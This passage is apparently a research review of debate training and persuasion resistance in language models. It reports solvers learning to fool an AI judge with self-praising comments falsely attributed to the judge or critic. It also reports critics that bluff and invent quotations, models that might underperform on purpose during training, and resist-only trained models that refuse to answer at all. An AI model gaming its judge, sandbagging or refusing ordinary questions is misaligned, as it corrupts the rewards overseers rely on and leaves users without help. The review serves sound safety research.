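The 45% figure is less certain than the direction of the result, because it is the ratio of two small differences and the answer-key figure comes from a single run. If the true peak with the answer key were 75.9%, the low end of the paper's 95% interval, the same 2.1 points would close about two-thirds of the gap. The paper acknowledges that its intervals are also too narrow, because they treat several attempts at one problem as independent.

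The results after the peak matter more. With the judge alone, accuracy fell while the reward kept rising. With a critic, accuracy stayed close to its peak for many more steps. Developers need an answer key to see where the peak is, and if they had one, they wouldn't need the judge. Without one, they could easily train past the peak and see only rising rewards.

Debate also took longer to reach its best accuracy. The researchers cut the learning rate by three quarters to keep training stable, and only about half of each batch trained the solver.

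### Tracking the judge's mistakes

Kenton and colleagues tracked judge hacking with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which measures how well the judge's verdicts match the answer key:

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) ÷ √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)]

TP is the number of right answers the judge approves, TN the wrong answers it rejects, FP the wrong answers it approves and FN the right answers it rejects. A score of 1 means every verdict is correct, and 0 means the verdicts are unrelated to whether the answers are right.

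Accuracy alone could hide the fact that a judge had been hacked. Suppose 70 of 100 answers are right. A judge that approves 69 of the right answers and 29 of the wrong ones is correct 70% of the time, but its Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) is only 0.06. A judge that approves 65 right answers and 5 wrong ones has an MCC of 0.76. In the experiment, the MCC fell steadily when the judge worked alone and stayed stable for much longer when a critic took part.

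The transcripts show that when the judge had no critic to help it, the solver learned to fool it by writing comments that praised its own solution and attributing them to the judge or an opponent. About 90% of solutions contained such comments 30% of the way through training, and almost all did by 60%. The judge's replies shrank from about 3,000 words to 500, and its checking became superficial.

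One solution from late in training concerned a boss who puts nine numbered letters on a secretary's pile during the day, each on top of the last. The secretary always types the top letter, and has typed letter 8 by lunchtime. The task was to count the possible orders for the afternoon's typing. The solver assumed that letter 9 always comes first after lunch and answered 128. The correct answer is 704, because letter 9 might already have been typed or might arrive partway through the afternoon. After its mistake, the solver added remarks such as "Bob can't find flaws". Bob was the critic's name in the prompts, although this run had no critic. The judge repeated the solver's steps and approved the answer.

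Solvers that faced a critic didn't develop this habit, though they still took shortcuts and occasionally declared a problem flawed. In one debate, the solver minimised an expression by using a boundary value that the variables couldn't reach. The critic pointed out, in under 100 words, that an equation needing three positive roots would have only one real root at that value. The judge worked through the algebra and rejected the answer.

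### Why the critic needed a word limit

These results depended on a word limit. In preliminary runs without one, the critic wrote longer and longer critiques and soon won on almost all prompts, because the judge favoured wordy arguments. In a post about *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, the team adds that the solver's accuracy collapsed. A likely reason is that a solver gets almost no information about which answers to give if it loses whether its answer is right or wrong.

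The remedy was to limit critiques to 50, 100 or 150 words and reduce the reward for critiques that ran over. The critic could still reason in private at any length. All three limits kept the game balanced and gave similar accuracy, although at 150 words the critic became more aggressive and sometimes dominated.

A limit on length didn't stop the critic from arguing dishonestly. It often found real gaps in the solution, but it also raised trivial objections to the problem's wording, wrote in capitals and announced catastrophic flaws. Some prompts included an instruction to confirm correct solutions. The critic often followed it early in training, but by the end it rarely conceded anything, because it was rewarded only for votes against the solver.

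The team accepts some of this. After training, a developer keeps the solver's first answer and discards the critic, so a misleading critique does no direct harm if it pushes the solver to write solutions that can withstand attack. The team compares the critic to a defence lawyer, who argues as strongly as possible whether or not the client is guilty. The critic also has an advantage because it can adapt its attack to a finished solution.

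But a word limit also restricts good critiques. A critic can explain the unreachable boundary value in a few sentences, but it may not have room to explain a subtle error spread over several steps. If it can't, the judge will accept the wrong solution, and training will reinforce the error.

A weaker judge made the critic's behaviour worse. When the researchers removed the judge's private reasoning and limited its replies to fewer than fifty words, the critic mostly bluffed, often inventing quotations from the solution. Letting the solver reply raised the weaker judge's accuracy almost to the level the ordinary judge had reached without a reply from the solver. The solver used its reply partly to write in capitals and make accusations of its own, but the judge paid more attention to the mathematics. A reply from the solver had not helped the ordinary judge.

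### A similar game in which the critic hacked the judge

Wells and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-30B-A3B in a similar game. The solver's accuracy rose, and with a weak judge it rose more than it did without a critic. But the judge's verdicts got worse, because the critic learned to condemn every solution in harsh language. In the longer debates, the critic first called the solution correct, then attacked it in the final turn, when the solver could no longer reply.

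Kenton and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to task difficulty. Qwen3-30B-A3B could solve most of the problems and assess most of the solutions before training, so Wells and colleagues limited its reasoning to 768 tokens to leave room for improvement. The Gemini model had plenty of room to improve in both roles.

That explanation is plausible, because when most solutions are right, an honest critic has little to report and bluffing becomes the main way to win. But the word limit may matter as much. The Gemini critic also came to dominate the game on the harder problems when its critiques had no word limit. The two experiments used different models, judges and training methods, so nobody can yet say which difference was decisive. Repeating the Qwen experiment with a 100-word limit on critiques would help settle this.

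The solver could still improve under a hacked judge because training compares attempts at the same problem with one another. If the judge rejects most solutions but rejects correct ones slightly less often, training still favors correct solutions. It stops favoring them once the judge rejects everything.

Carefully designed rewards don't guarantee good results either. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou trained models in prover-estimator debate with rewards matched to the theory, and report that the incentives broke down in practice. Their tasks also had checkable answers.

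### Whether the critic has to learn

Training the critic is expensive and creates a second model that can exploit the judge's flaws, so a developer might prefer a fixed critic. In preliminary runs, Kenton and colleagues found that fixed critics did no better than no critic, and they concluded that the critic has to be trained alongside the solver.

Arcadia Alignment, a research group, found otherwise in 2026 with a cheaper substitute for training called best-of-n. The experimenter draws n answers and keeps the one the judge scores highest, which imitates the pressure of training without changing the model. If a pool of N answers is ranked from 1 (worst) to N (best), then

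P(the answer ranked k is chosen) = (k ÷ N)ⁿ − ((k − 1) ÷ N)ⁿ

With 50 answers and n = 10, the judge's favourite answer is chosen 18% of the time instead of 2%. Applying the same method to the critiques puts pressure on the critic, and the experimenter can vary the two pressures independently.

The 28 problems covered programming, formal proofs and visual puzzles. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions to each problem and 50 critiques of each solution, and Qwen3.6-35B judged them. On programming problems, choosing solutions the judge favored raised the solver's win rate but lowered its accuracy. Adding a critique removed this effect. Choosing the most damaging critiques instead of ordinary ones made no clear difference to accuracy on any of the three kinds of problem.

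Best-of-n can only select from what a model already writes, while reinforcement learning can develop a trick gradually and carry it from one problem to the next, as the solver did when it learned to impersonate the judge. An untrained critic may therefore be good enough against best-of-n but too weak against reinforcement learning. Arcadia Alignment also suggests that a trained critic might become useful only when the solver starts to exploit an untrained one, and its experiments may not have reached that point.

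The May 2026 experiment by Elasky and colleagues fits the same pattern. Critics with no debate training made weak judges less likely to approve wrong solutions, without much changing how often the judges rejected right ones. This is useful for training because approving a wrong solution rewards the model for flawed reasoning, which is worse than withholding a reward for a right one, though the collapse under unlimited critiques shows that withholding too many rewards is also harmful. But nobody trained a solver on these verdicts, so the experiment shows only that a critic can make rewards more accurate at the start of training, not how long they would stay accurate.

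### Training to persuade and training to be right

A developer who has an answer key could reward debaters for leading the judge to the correct answer instead of for winning. In October 2025, Reedi, Gaven and colleagues compared these two goals in *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization*. They used the same reading task as Arnesen and colleagues, and improved the debaters' prompts without changing the models' weights.

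The researchers began with 35 prompts, five for each of seven styles, including rationality, authority and deception. In each of 20 generations, they dropped half of the prompts in every style and had a model write variations on the rest. They kept the prompts that won debates when the goal was persuasion, and those that, in pairs, helped the judge choose the right answer when the goal was truth.

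With persuasion, the gap between accuracy on the questions used for selection and accuracy on new questions was up to 13.94% smaller, and accuracy on new questions was as good or better. Reedi and colleagues conclude that pressure to persuade produces reasoning that transfers better.

The evidence for that is weak. Some versions of the experiment used as few as three questions for selection and three for testing. A small gap between accuracy on the selection and test questions can also come from doing worse on the selection questions, and prompts selected for persuasion could not overfit to the correct answers because those answers were not used to select them. For the 7-billion-parameter model, a prompt's rating in debates correlated at 0.89 with the judge's accuracy on new questions. But the prompts included a deliberately inept style, which probably inflates the correlation because a very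 poor debater loses debates and also gives the judge little information.

One run is concerning because deceptive prompts overtook rational ones in the last two generations, after rational prompts had led for most of the run. Twenty generations may be too few to show what selection for persuasion eventually produces.

In the Google DeepMind experiment, Kenton and colleagues found a similar gap, but their explanation is less reassuring. Rewards on old and new problems differed less when a judge gave them than when they came from the answer key, and this contrast grew when the researchers used only a fifth of the training problems. They infer that a model that learns to fool a judge on some problems can easily do so on others, because the same weakness works on many problems, while mathematical skill is more specific to the problem. A small gap may therefore mean that a model has learned a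 general way to persuade, but not necessarily that it reasons better in general.

Training a model to persuade a judge sometimes also makes it more accurate. In another test, the solver was prompted to write a convincing solution with a wrong answer. Training still brought its accuracy close to the usual peak, probably because a right answer was the easiest way to win the judge's votes. A model with a hidden aim could be harder to correct than one following a prompt, because it might avoid its best answers during training, so that training never rewards them. Brown, Kirch and colleagues have tried to build debaters that do this on chosen topics, to test whether debate training can overcome it.

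The judge can also limit how well a critic learns, even when the critic is rewarded only for arguing for the correct verdict. Kenton and colleagues used the answer key to train critics on solutions from a fixed model. A critic learned to classify solutions reasonably well when it was rewarded for classifying them correctly, but improved only slowly when it was rewarded for convincing the judge of the correct verdict. The model could learn to recognise correct solutions but had trouble persuading the judge, either because the judge's votes were too erratic to learn from or because the judge tended to keep its initial verdict.

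### Questions without an answer key

Developers need a judge most for questions with no answer key, such as whether a research plan is promising or a summary is fair. Success on mathematics is limited evidence of success on these questions. A critic can almost always find something to object to in a research plan, and the dispute may never come down to a step the judge can check. Persuasive writing is also harder to tell apart from sound reasoning when the disagreement is partly about values.

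In one respect, mathematics may make debate look less effective than it is. The judge had to rule on the final answer alone, and a solution with flawed reasoning can still reach the right answer. Finding a flaw therefore didn't determine the verdict, and the judge often had to solve the problem itself. A serious flaw in an essay's reasoning would count directly against the essay.

The larger difficulty is knowing whether training has worked. Without an answer key, nobody can calculate the judge's MCC or see accuracy fall. Arcadia Alignment worries that on questions like these, models will become convincing faster than they become accurate. The rewards would look much the same whether or not that happened.

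The Google DeepMind team suggests using a stronger model, kept out of training, in place of the answer key. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) shows how this could mislead. In that experiment, models trained against judges that reason before ruling earned high scores from a separate, stronger judge by writing text that exploits weaknesses in judges. The same text also did well on a common benchmark judged by GPT-4.1. A stronger judge can't reveal that a model has exploited a weakness in the training judge if it has the same weakness.

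Human experts who haven't seen the debates could instead grade answers from several stages of training. If the judge's approval kept rising while the experts' grades levelled off or fell, the developer would have reason to suspect judge hacking. But the experts would need to agree with one another reasonably well, which the two law graduates in Suttle and Lillis's study did not.

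## Making a model resist bad arguments and accept good ones

A model that never changes its answer can't be talked into an error, but it can't be corrected either. The goal is therefore to increase selectivity, which is the beneficial adoption rate minus the harmful adoption rate. The table illustrates this with invented numbers. Each model starts with 60 right answers out of 100. A persuader then argues for a wrong answer wherever the model is right, and for the right answer wherever it is wrong.

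| Invented model | Harmful adoption | Beneficial adoption | Selectivity | Right answers afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never changes its answer | 0% | 0% | 0 points | 60 |
| Always changes its answer | 100% | 100% | 0 points | 40 |
| Changes selectively | 10% | 70% | 60 points | 82 |

A test that checks only whether a model keeps its right answers would score the stubborn model at 100% and the selective one at 90%. *Room to Reconsider* (2026) notes that studies of how models respond to challenges have mostly checked only this.

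### Instructions to think independently

The easiest remedy is to add a sentence or two to the prompt. Hao and colleagues told GPT-4o to work through the question again by itself, and to change its answer only if it found a concrete reason why its first answer was wrong and the alternative was better. The model saw the other copies' answers but not their reasoning, so it had to come up with any such reason itself.

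They first tried the instruction on correct answers that GPT-4o had kept when asked again. A statistical model picked out the 20% of these that seemed most likely to change. In this group, harmful adoption fell from 52.7% to 39.1% and accuracy rose from 42.5% to 57.1%. But the experimenters had used the answer key to choose only cases where the model started with the correct answer. In such cases, any instruction that makes a model change its answers less often will raise accuracy, including an instruction never to change them.

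In ordinary use there is no answer key, so Hao and colleagues ranked all 5,200 disputed answers by how likely the model was to switch, regardless of whether the new answer would be correct, and gave the instruction for the top fifth. Based on the published percentages, GPT-4o made about 15 fewer harmful switches among those 1,040 answers, 22 fewer beneficial ones and 57 fewer from one wrong answer to another. Accuracy changed by −0.8 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −3.5 to +2.0.

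Better targeting would require predicting which switches will do harm, and the available predictors are weak. Given one answer that would switch from right to wrong and one that wouldn't, the best predictor ranked the first as riskier 66% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. GPT-4o's own confidence hardly helps, since it averaged 99% on right answers and 97% on wrong ones. *Room to Reconsider* likewise finds that a model's ability to distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones limits the value of remedies applied only in selected cases.

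That paper also reports that a model's response to a bare challenge depends on how much it can write before answering. If the model has room to reason, the challenge can prompt it to correct itself, even though the challenge contains no information about the question. A developer who tests an instruction with one-word answers may therefore get a misleading result.

When Huang and colleagues asked models to state their confidence, resistance to false claims fell in 12 of 18 combinations of model and subject, although the request might seem like another way to encourage reflection. Resistance rose in most of the other combinations, mainly for two small models that had resisted very little to begin with.

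Shapira and colleagues propose a test for whether an instruction has made a model better at judging when to change its answer or only less likely to change it. The same position comes once from the user and once from an outside source that the prompt describes as reliable, and half of the questions are ones the model first answered incorrectly. Their instructions warn only about the user, so if the model also stops changing its answers in response to the reliable source, the instruction has suppressed warranted updates.

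### Training on both kinds of persuasion

In 2024, Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal, in *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion*, introduced Persuasion-Balanced Training, which teaches a model from examples of good and bad changes of mind. It builds the examples as follows:

1. Two small models, Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, answer a trivia question separately and then discuss it for up to four turns in all.
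2. At each turn the speaker writes several alternative replies. A persuader tries logic, emotion and credibility, and a listener tries being receptive and being resistant. The conversation branches into a tree.
3. Each reply gets a score, which is 1 if its answer is right and 0 if not, plus the scores of all the replies that follow from it.
4. Wherever two alternative replies give different answers, the one with the higher score becomes the preferred example and the other the rejected one.

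A right answer that leads to two more right answers scores 3, while a wrong answer that leads to one right answer scores 1. But a branch ends when the two models agree, so a wrong answer that prolongs the discussion can outscore a right one that ends it.

Resisting was the better choice in more pairs than accepting, so the researchers dropped some of the pairs that favoured resisting to balance the two. They then trained the model with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes a model more likely to write the preferred reply in each pair. For comparison, they trained other copies only on accepting or only on resisting. The table shows the results on new trivia discussions, half with a misleading message and half with a correct one.

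| Training | Mistral-7B: right answers kept | Mistral-7B: wrong answers corrected | Llama-3.1-70B: right answers kept | Llama-3.1-70B: wrong answers corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.3% | 65.6% | 54.5% | 61.5% |
| Accepting only | 20.9% | 62.6% | 41.7% | 66.2% |
| Resisting only | 64.7% | 22.4% | 50.7% | 13.7% |
| Both | 53.0% | 59.2% | 80.4% | 68.7% |

After training only on resistance, Mistral-7B made two-thirds fewer corrections, probably because holding firm was correct in every training example, so the model could score well without considering what the other side had written. The larger model got worse at both resisting bad arguments and accepting good ones, and in some runs it learned to refuse to answer questions at all.

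Tests that measured only resistance did not reveal this failure. On FARM's false claims, the resist-only version of Llama-3.1-70B was persuaded least often (15%, against 23% with balanced training and 61% with no training). When a user asked "Are you sure?", its accuracy fell by only 0.4 points, but its accuracy before the question was just 44%, compared with 73% for the untrained model.

Balanced training seems to have taught models to compare answers rather than arguments. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues could predict with 96% accuracy whether their 8-billion-parameter model would switch answers, using only the probabilities it gave to its own answer and the rival one. How confident the other speaker sounded made no significant difference, which is an improvement. But a model that decides this way may reject a sound argument if it considers the conclusion unlikely.

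Tan and colleagues extended the idea to exam and safety questions with a method they call Holistic DPO. GPT-4o-mini wrote replies to the three persuasive messages in each conversation, refuting the misleading ones and accepting the correct ones. Each message gave two training pairs. The preferred response was GPT-4o-mini's reply rather than Llama-3.1-8B's original one in the first pair, and the correct option when the question was asked again in the second. The table compares Holistic DPO with training only on refutations, and with prompting the model to be cautious but accept correct information.

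| Llama-3.1-8B | Exam: beneficial | Exam: harmful | Exam: selectivity | Safety: beneficial | Safety: harmful | Safety: selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 98.7% | 96.7% | 2 points | 71.7% | 94.2% | −23 points |
| Cautious prompt | 98.6% | 94.8% | 4 points | 87.3% | 81.1% | 6 points |
| Refutations only | 14.4% | 6.6% | 8 points | 1.2% | 0.7% | 1 point |
| Both kinds of reply | 89.4% | 73.5% | 16 points | 70.3% | 14.0% | 56 points |

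Training on both kinds of reply gave the highest selectivity on both sets of questions, but on exam questions the model still gave up nearly three-quarters of its right answers. The two sets probably differ because training could teach the model to answer safety questions but not exam questions. Its accuracy before any persuasion rose from 72% to 89% on safety questions and stayed at about 37% on exam questions. Safe answers resemble one another, so a model can learn to recognise them, but it can't learn law and chemistry from practice conversations about some 650 exam questions.

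The prompt improved both rates on safety questions, although Tan and colleagues call its effect limited. Hao and colleagues' instruction to GPT-4o did not improve both.

### Training only against false claims

In January 2026, Huang and colleagues tried a simpler kind of training. For each of six models, they collected 500 cases in which a false argument had persuaded the model to abandon a correct answer. They trained the model on 400 of these to name the persuasive tactic and keep its answer. The table compares the share of answers the models kept through four rounds of persuasion after this training with the share they kept when a prompt told them to maintain correct answers.

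| Model | No remedy | Prompt | Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 60.1% | 95.0% | 98.6% |
| Mistral-7B | 35.7% | 72.1% | 79.3% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 33.1% | 59.5% | 63.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 39.2% | 41.8% | 41.4% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 13.1% | 39.2% | 13.7% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 9.1% | 24.5% | 11.5% |

The prompt alone produced most of the improvement that training did for GPT-4o-mini, and it clearly beat training for both Llama models. The comparison between models is less informative because Huang and colleagues trained GPT-4o-mini through OpenAI's service and the other five with QLoRA, which adjusts only a small set of added weights. This difference in method may explain part of GPT-4o-mini's lead.

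Every argument in the test was for a false answer, so a model could score 98.6% either by recognising bad arguments or by ignoring all arguments. Given what happened to the resist-only models in the two earlier studies, a developer should assume the model is ignoring all arguments until a test with correct ones shows otherwise.

### Judges that look for their own bias

Yin, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Can Debias Itself*, tested two ways to reduce bias in a model used as a judge without training it. One is a warning in the prompt that describes a bias before the judge reads the answers. The other, self-debiasing, asks the judge to check its first verdict for that bias and then decide again.

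Their October 2026 experiment covered seven biases, three of them with new tests built from pairs of right and wrong answers. In the authority test, another model added invented citations and scholarly jargon to the wrong answer and left the right one plain. The second new test paired a confident wrong answer with a hesitant right one, and the third paired a professionally formatted wrong answer with a plain right one. Self-debiasing improved the result in 20 of 21 combinations of judge and bias. The table shows accuracy on the authority test, where the judges did worst.

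| Judge | Ordinary prompt | Advance warning | Self-debiasing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.8% | 90.6% | 84.4% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 71.2% | 82.8% | 82.4% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 51.0% | 74.8% | 65.6% |

The warning worked better here because self-critique often missed the bias. Of the 106 verdicts that Claude Opus 4.6 got wrong, the warning fixed 62 and self-critique fixed 28. Typically the judge identified the citation as invented and the claim as false, but still labelled its verdict unbiased because the answer was relevant to the question.

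Self-critique depends less on knowing in advance which biases to look for. When Yin and colleagues asked Claude to look for any systematic bias without naming one, it did as well or nearly as well on most of the tests as when they named the bias. A separate 8-billion-parameter model trained to detect four of the biases did worse than no remedy in five of nine trials on the three biases it hadn't been trained on.

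In the new tests, however, the cue always favoured the wrong answer, so a judge that picked the plainer answer every time would have scored 100%. Yin and colleagues report that self-debiasing on the authority test didn't overturn correct verdicts, but all of those verdicts favoured answers without citations. The 2026 judges that Lukassen and colleagues tested already marked down good answers with invented citations, and a warning might lead them to mark down answers with real citations too.

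### Editing the model itself

In Sun and colleagues' account of persuasion, a false appeal redirects a few attention heads. They therefore added a very small correction to those heads and left the model's other weights unchanged. The correction uses two numbers from each token in the prompt to adjust how much attention the token gets. They trained it with a reward for attending more to the right option than to the one the appeal promoted, and a penalty for changing the model's answers when there was no appeal.

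On new questions, the correction raised accuracy under persuasion from 68% to 80% for Gemma-3 12B and from 49% to 90% for OLMo-2 7B, with gains for Llama-3 8B and Qwen3 4B in between. The models kept 95% to 96% of the right answers they gave without an appeal. Versions of the correction trained on only two of the three kinds of appeal (logic, emotion and credibility) still gained 9 to 45 points on the third.

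The side effects were larger when the models chose the best of four web pages, one of which contained an added instruction to favour it. The correction made them choose that page 29 to 47 percentage points less often, but it also changed 18% to 32% of their choices among untouched pages. Reversing the correction made models much easier to persuade, and their accuracy on the factual questions fell to between 7% and 37%.

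Sun and colleagues trained and tested the correction only on false appeals, so its effect on useful persuasion is unknown. There is reason to expect it to weaken that as well, because the model also uses the same heads to change its answer when new evidence justifies it. In every training example, the option being argued for was wrong, so the correction could have learned to suppress either false answers or whatever answer the prompt promotes. Only a test with appeals for right answers would distinguish these possibilities.

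Ma and colleagues also found, more generally, that models use overlapping neurons and attention heads to give in without evidence and to update on good evidence. Both training and adjustments made while a model runs often made it less likely to give in, but also less likely to update on good evidence. Removing the part shared by both behaviours from one of these run-time adjustments improved selectivity modestly, by an amount that varied between models.

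### What checking adds

Most of these remedies change how readily a model changes its answer. To raise selectivity, a remedy needs some signal of which answer is right. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a listener adopts 40% of the right answers argued to it and 40% of the wrong ones. An instruction that halves all changes lowers both rates to 20%, so selectivity stays at 0. If the listener may instead switch only when the new answer passes a check, and 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones pass, beneficial adoption falls to 36% and harmful adoption to 12%, which raises selectivity to 24 points.

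*Learning from Self-Debate* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion in theory. In its mathematical model, participants who update only on one another's answers get no closer to the truth, on average, in a round. Their average belief in the right answer rises if each also makes a private critique that favours the right answer more than that participant's current belief does.

The check has to depend on whether the claim is true, not on how well somebody argued for it. One way to do this is to withhold the argument, so that it can't sway the reviewer. In *When Tools Lie* (2026), the reviewer of a calculation sees the problem and the claimed result, but not who produced the result or how. *StateAct* (2026) does the same for agents that operate computers. When the agent reports that it has finished, a second model receives only the original task and access to the machine, and looks for the finished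 file or setting itself.

Another way is to break the argument into claims and test each with a tool. *Agent-Guided Process Verification for Mathematical Self-Correction* (2026) goes through a solution claim by claim, sends any algebra or counting to software that computes it exactly, and stops at the first claim that fails. The model then has a specific error to fix, unlike when it is only asked "Are you sure?"

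*Agent-as-a-Verifier* (2026) tested a checker that reviewed an agent's work while the agent was still working. The agent solved 11 of 12 sample problems from FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics questions, compared with 8 without the checker. On one problem, it reached the same wrong value with and without the checker, and corrected it only after the checker refuted it. On command-line tasks, the checked agent solved 16 that the unchecked one failed, and failed 6 that the unchecked one solved. Some of the gain may come from extra effort, because the checker could send the agent back to work up to three times.

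Checking answers without good evidence can make them worse. During development of *Vestrum* (2026), a system that tunes the software around an agent, an auditor checked every answer and changed 22, improving 2 and making 6 worse. *Vestrum* concludes that checking can reject a candidate answer but can't identify the right one, and that it helps only with evidence that distinguishes between the candidates. On moral and political questions, a checker can test only the factual premises.

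### Which remedy to try first

A reasonable order puts cheap remedies and those with a correctness signal ahead of the rest:

1. Find out whether the model needs to hear the arguments at all. In *The Cost of Consensus* (2026), models that reconsidered alone did at least as well as models that debated, for all three models tested on a set of hard exam questions.
2. Where a calculation, a program or a trusted document can settle a claim, check it before letting the model switch, and keep the persuader's prose away from the checker. (A critic in training, whose prose does reach the judge, needs a word limit.)
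3. Where no such check exists, give the model room to reason and try an instruction that asks it both to resist unsupported claims and to accept supported ones. Keep the instruction only if selectivity rises.
4. For a judge, add a warning about the cues it is likely to meet, and test it on pairs in which the better answer has the cue.
5. With access to training and a set of questions with known answers, train on good and bad persuasion together. Training only on resistance makes sense only where nobody will ever have a valid correction to offer.
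6. Leave edits to attention heads to researchers until somebody has tested them on correct arguments.
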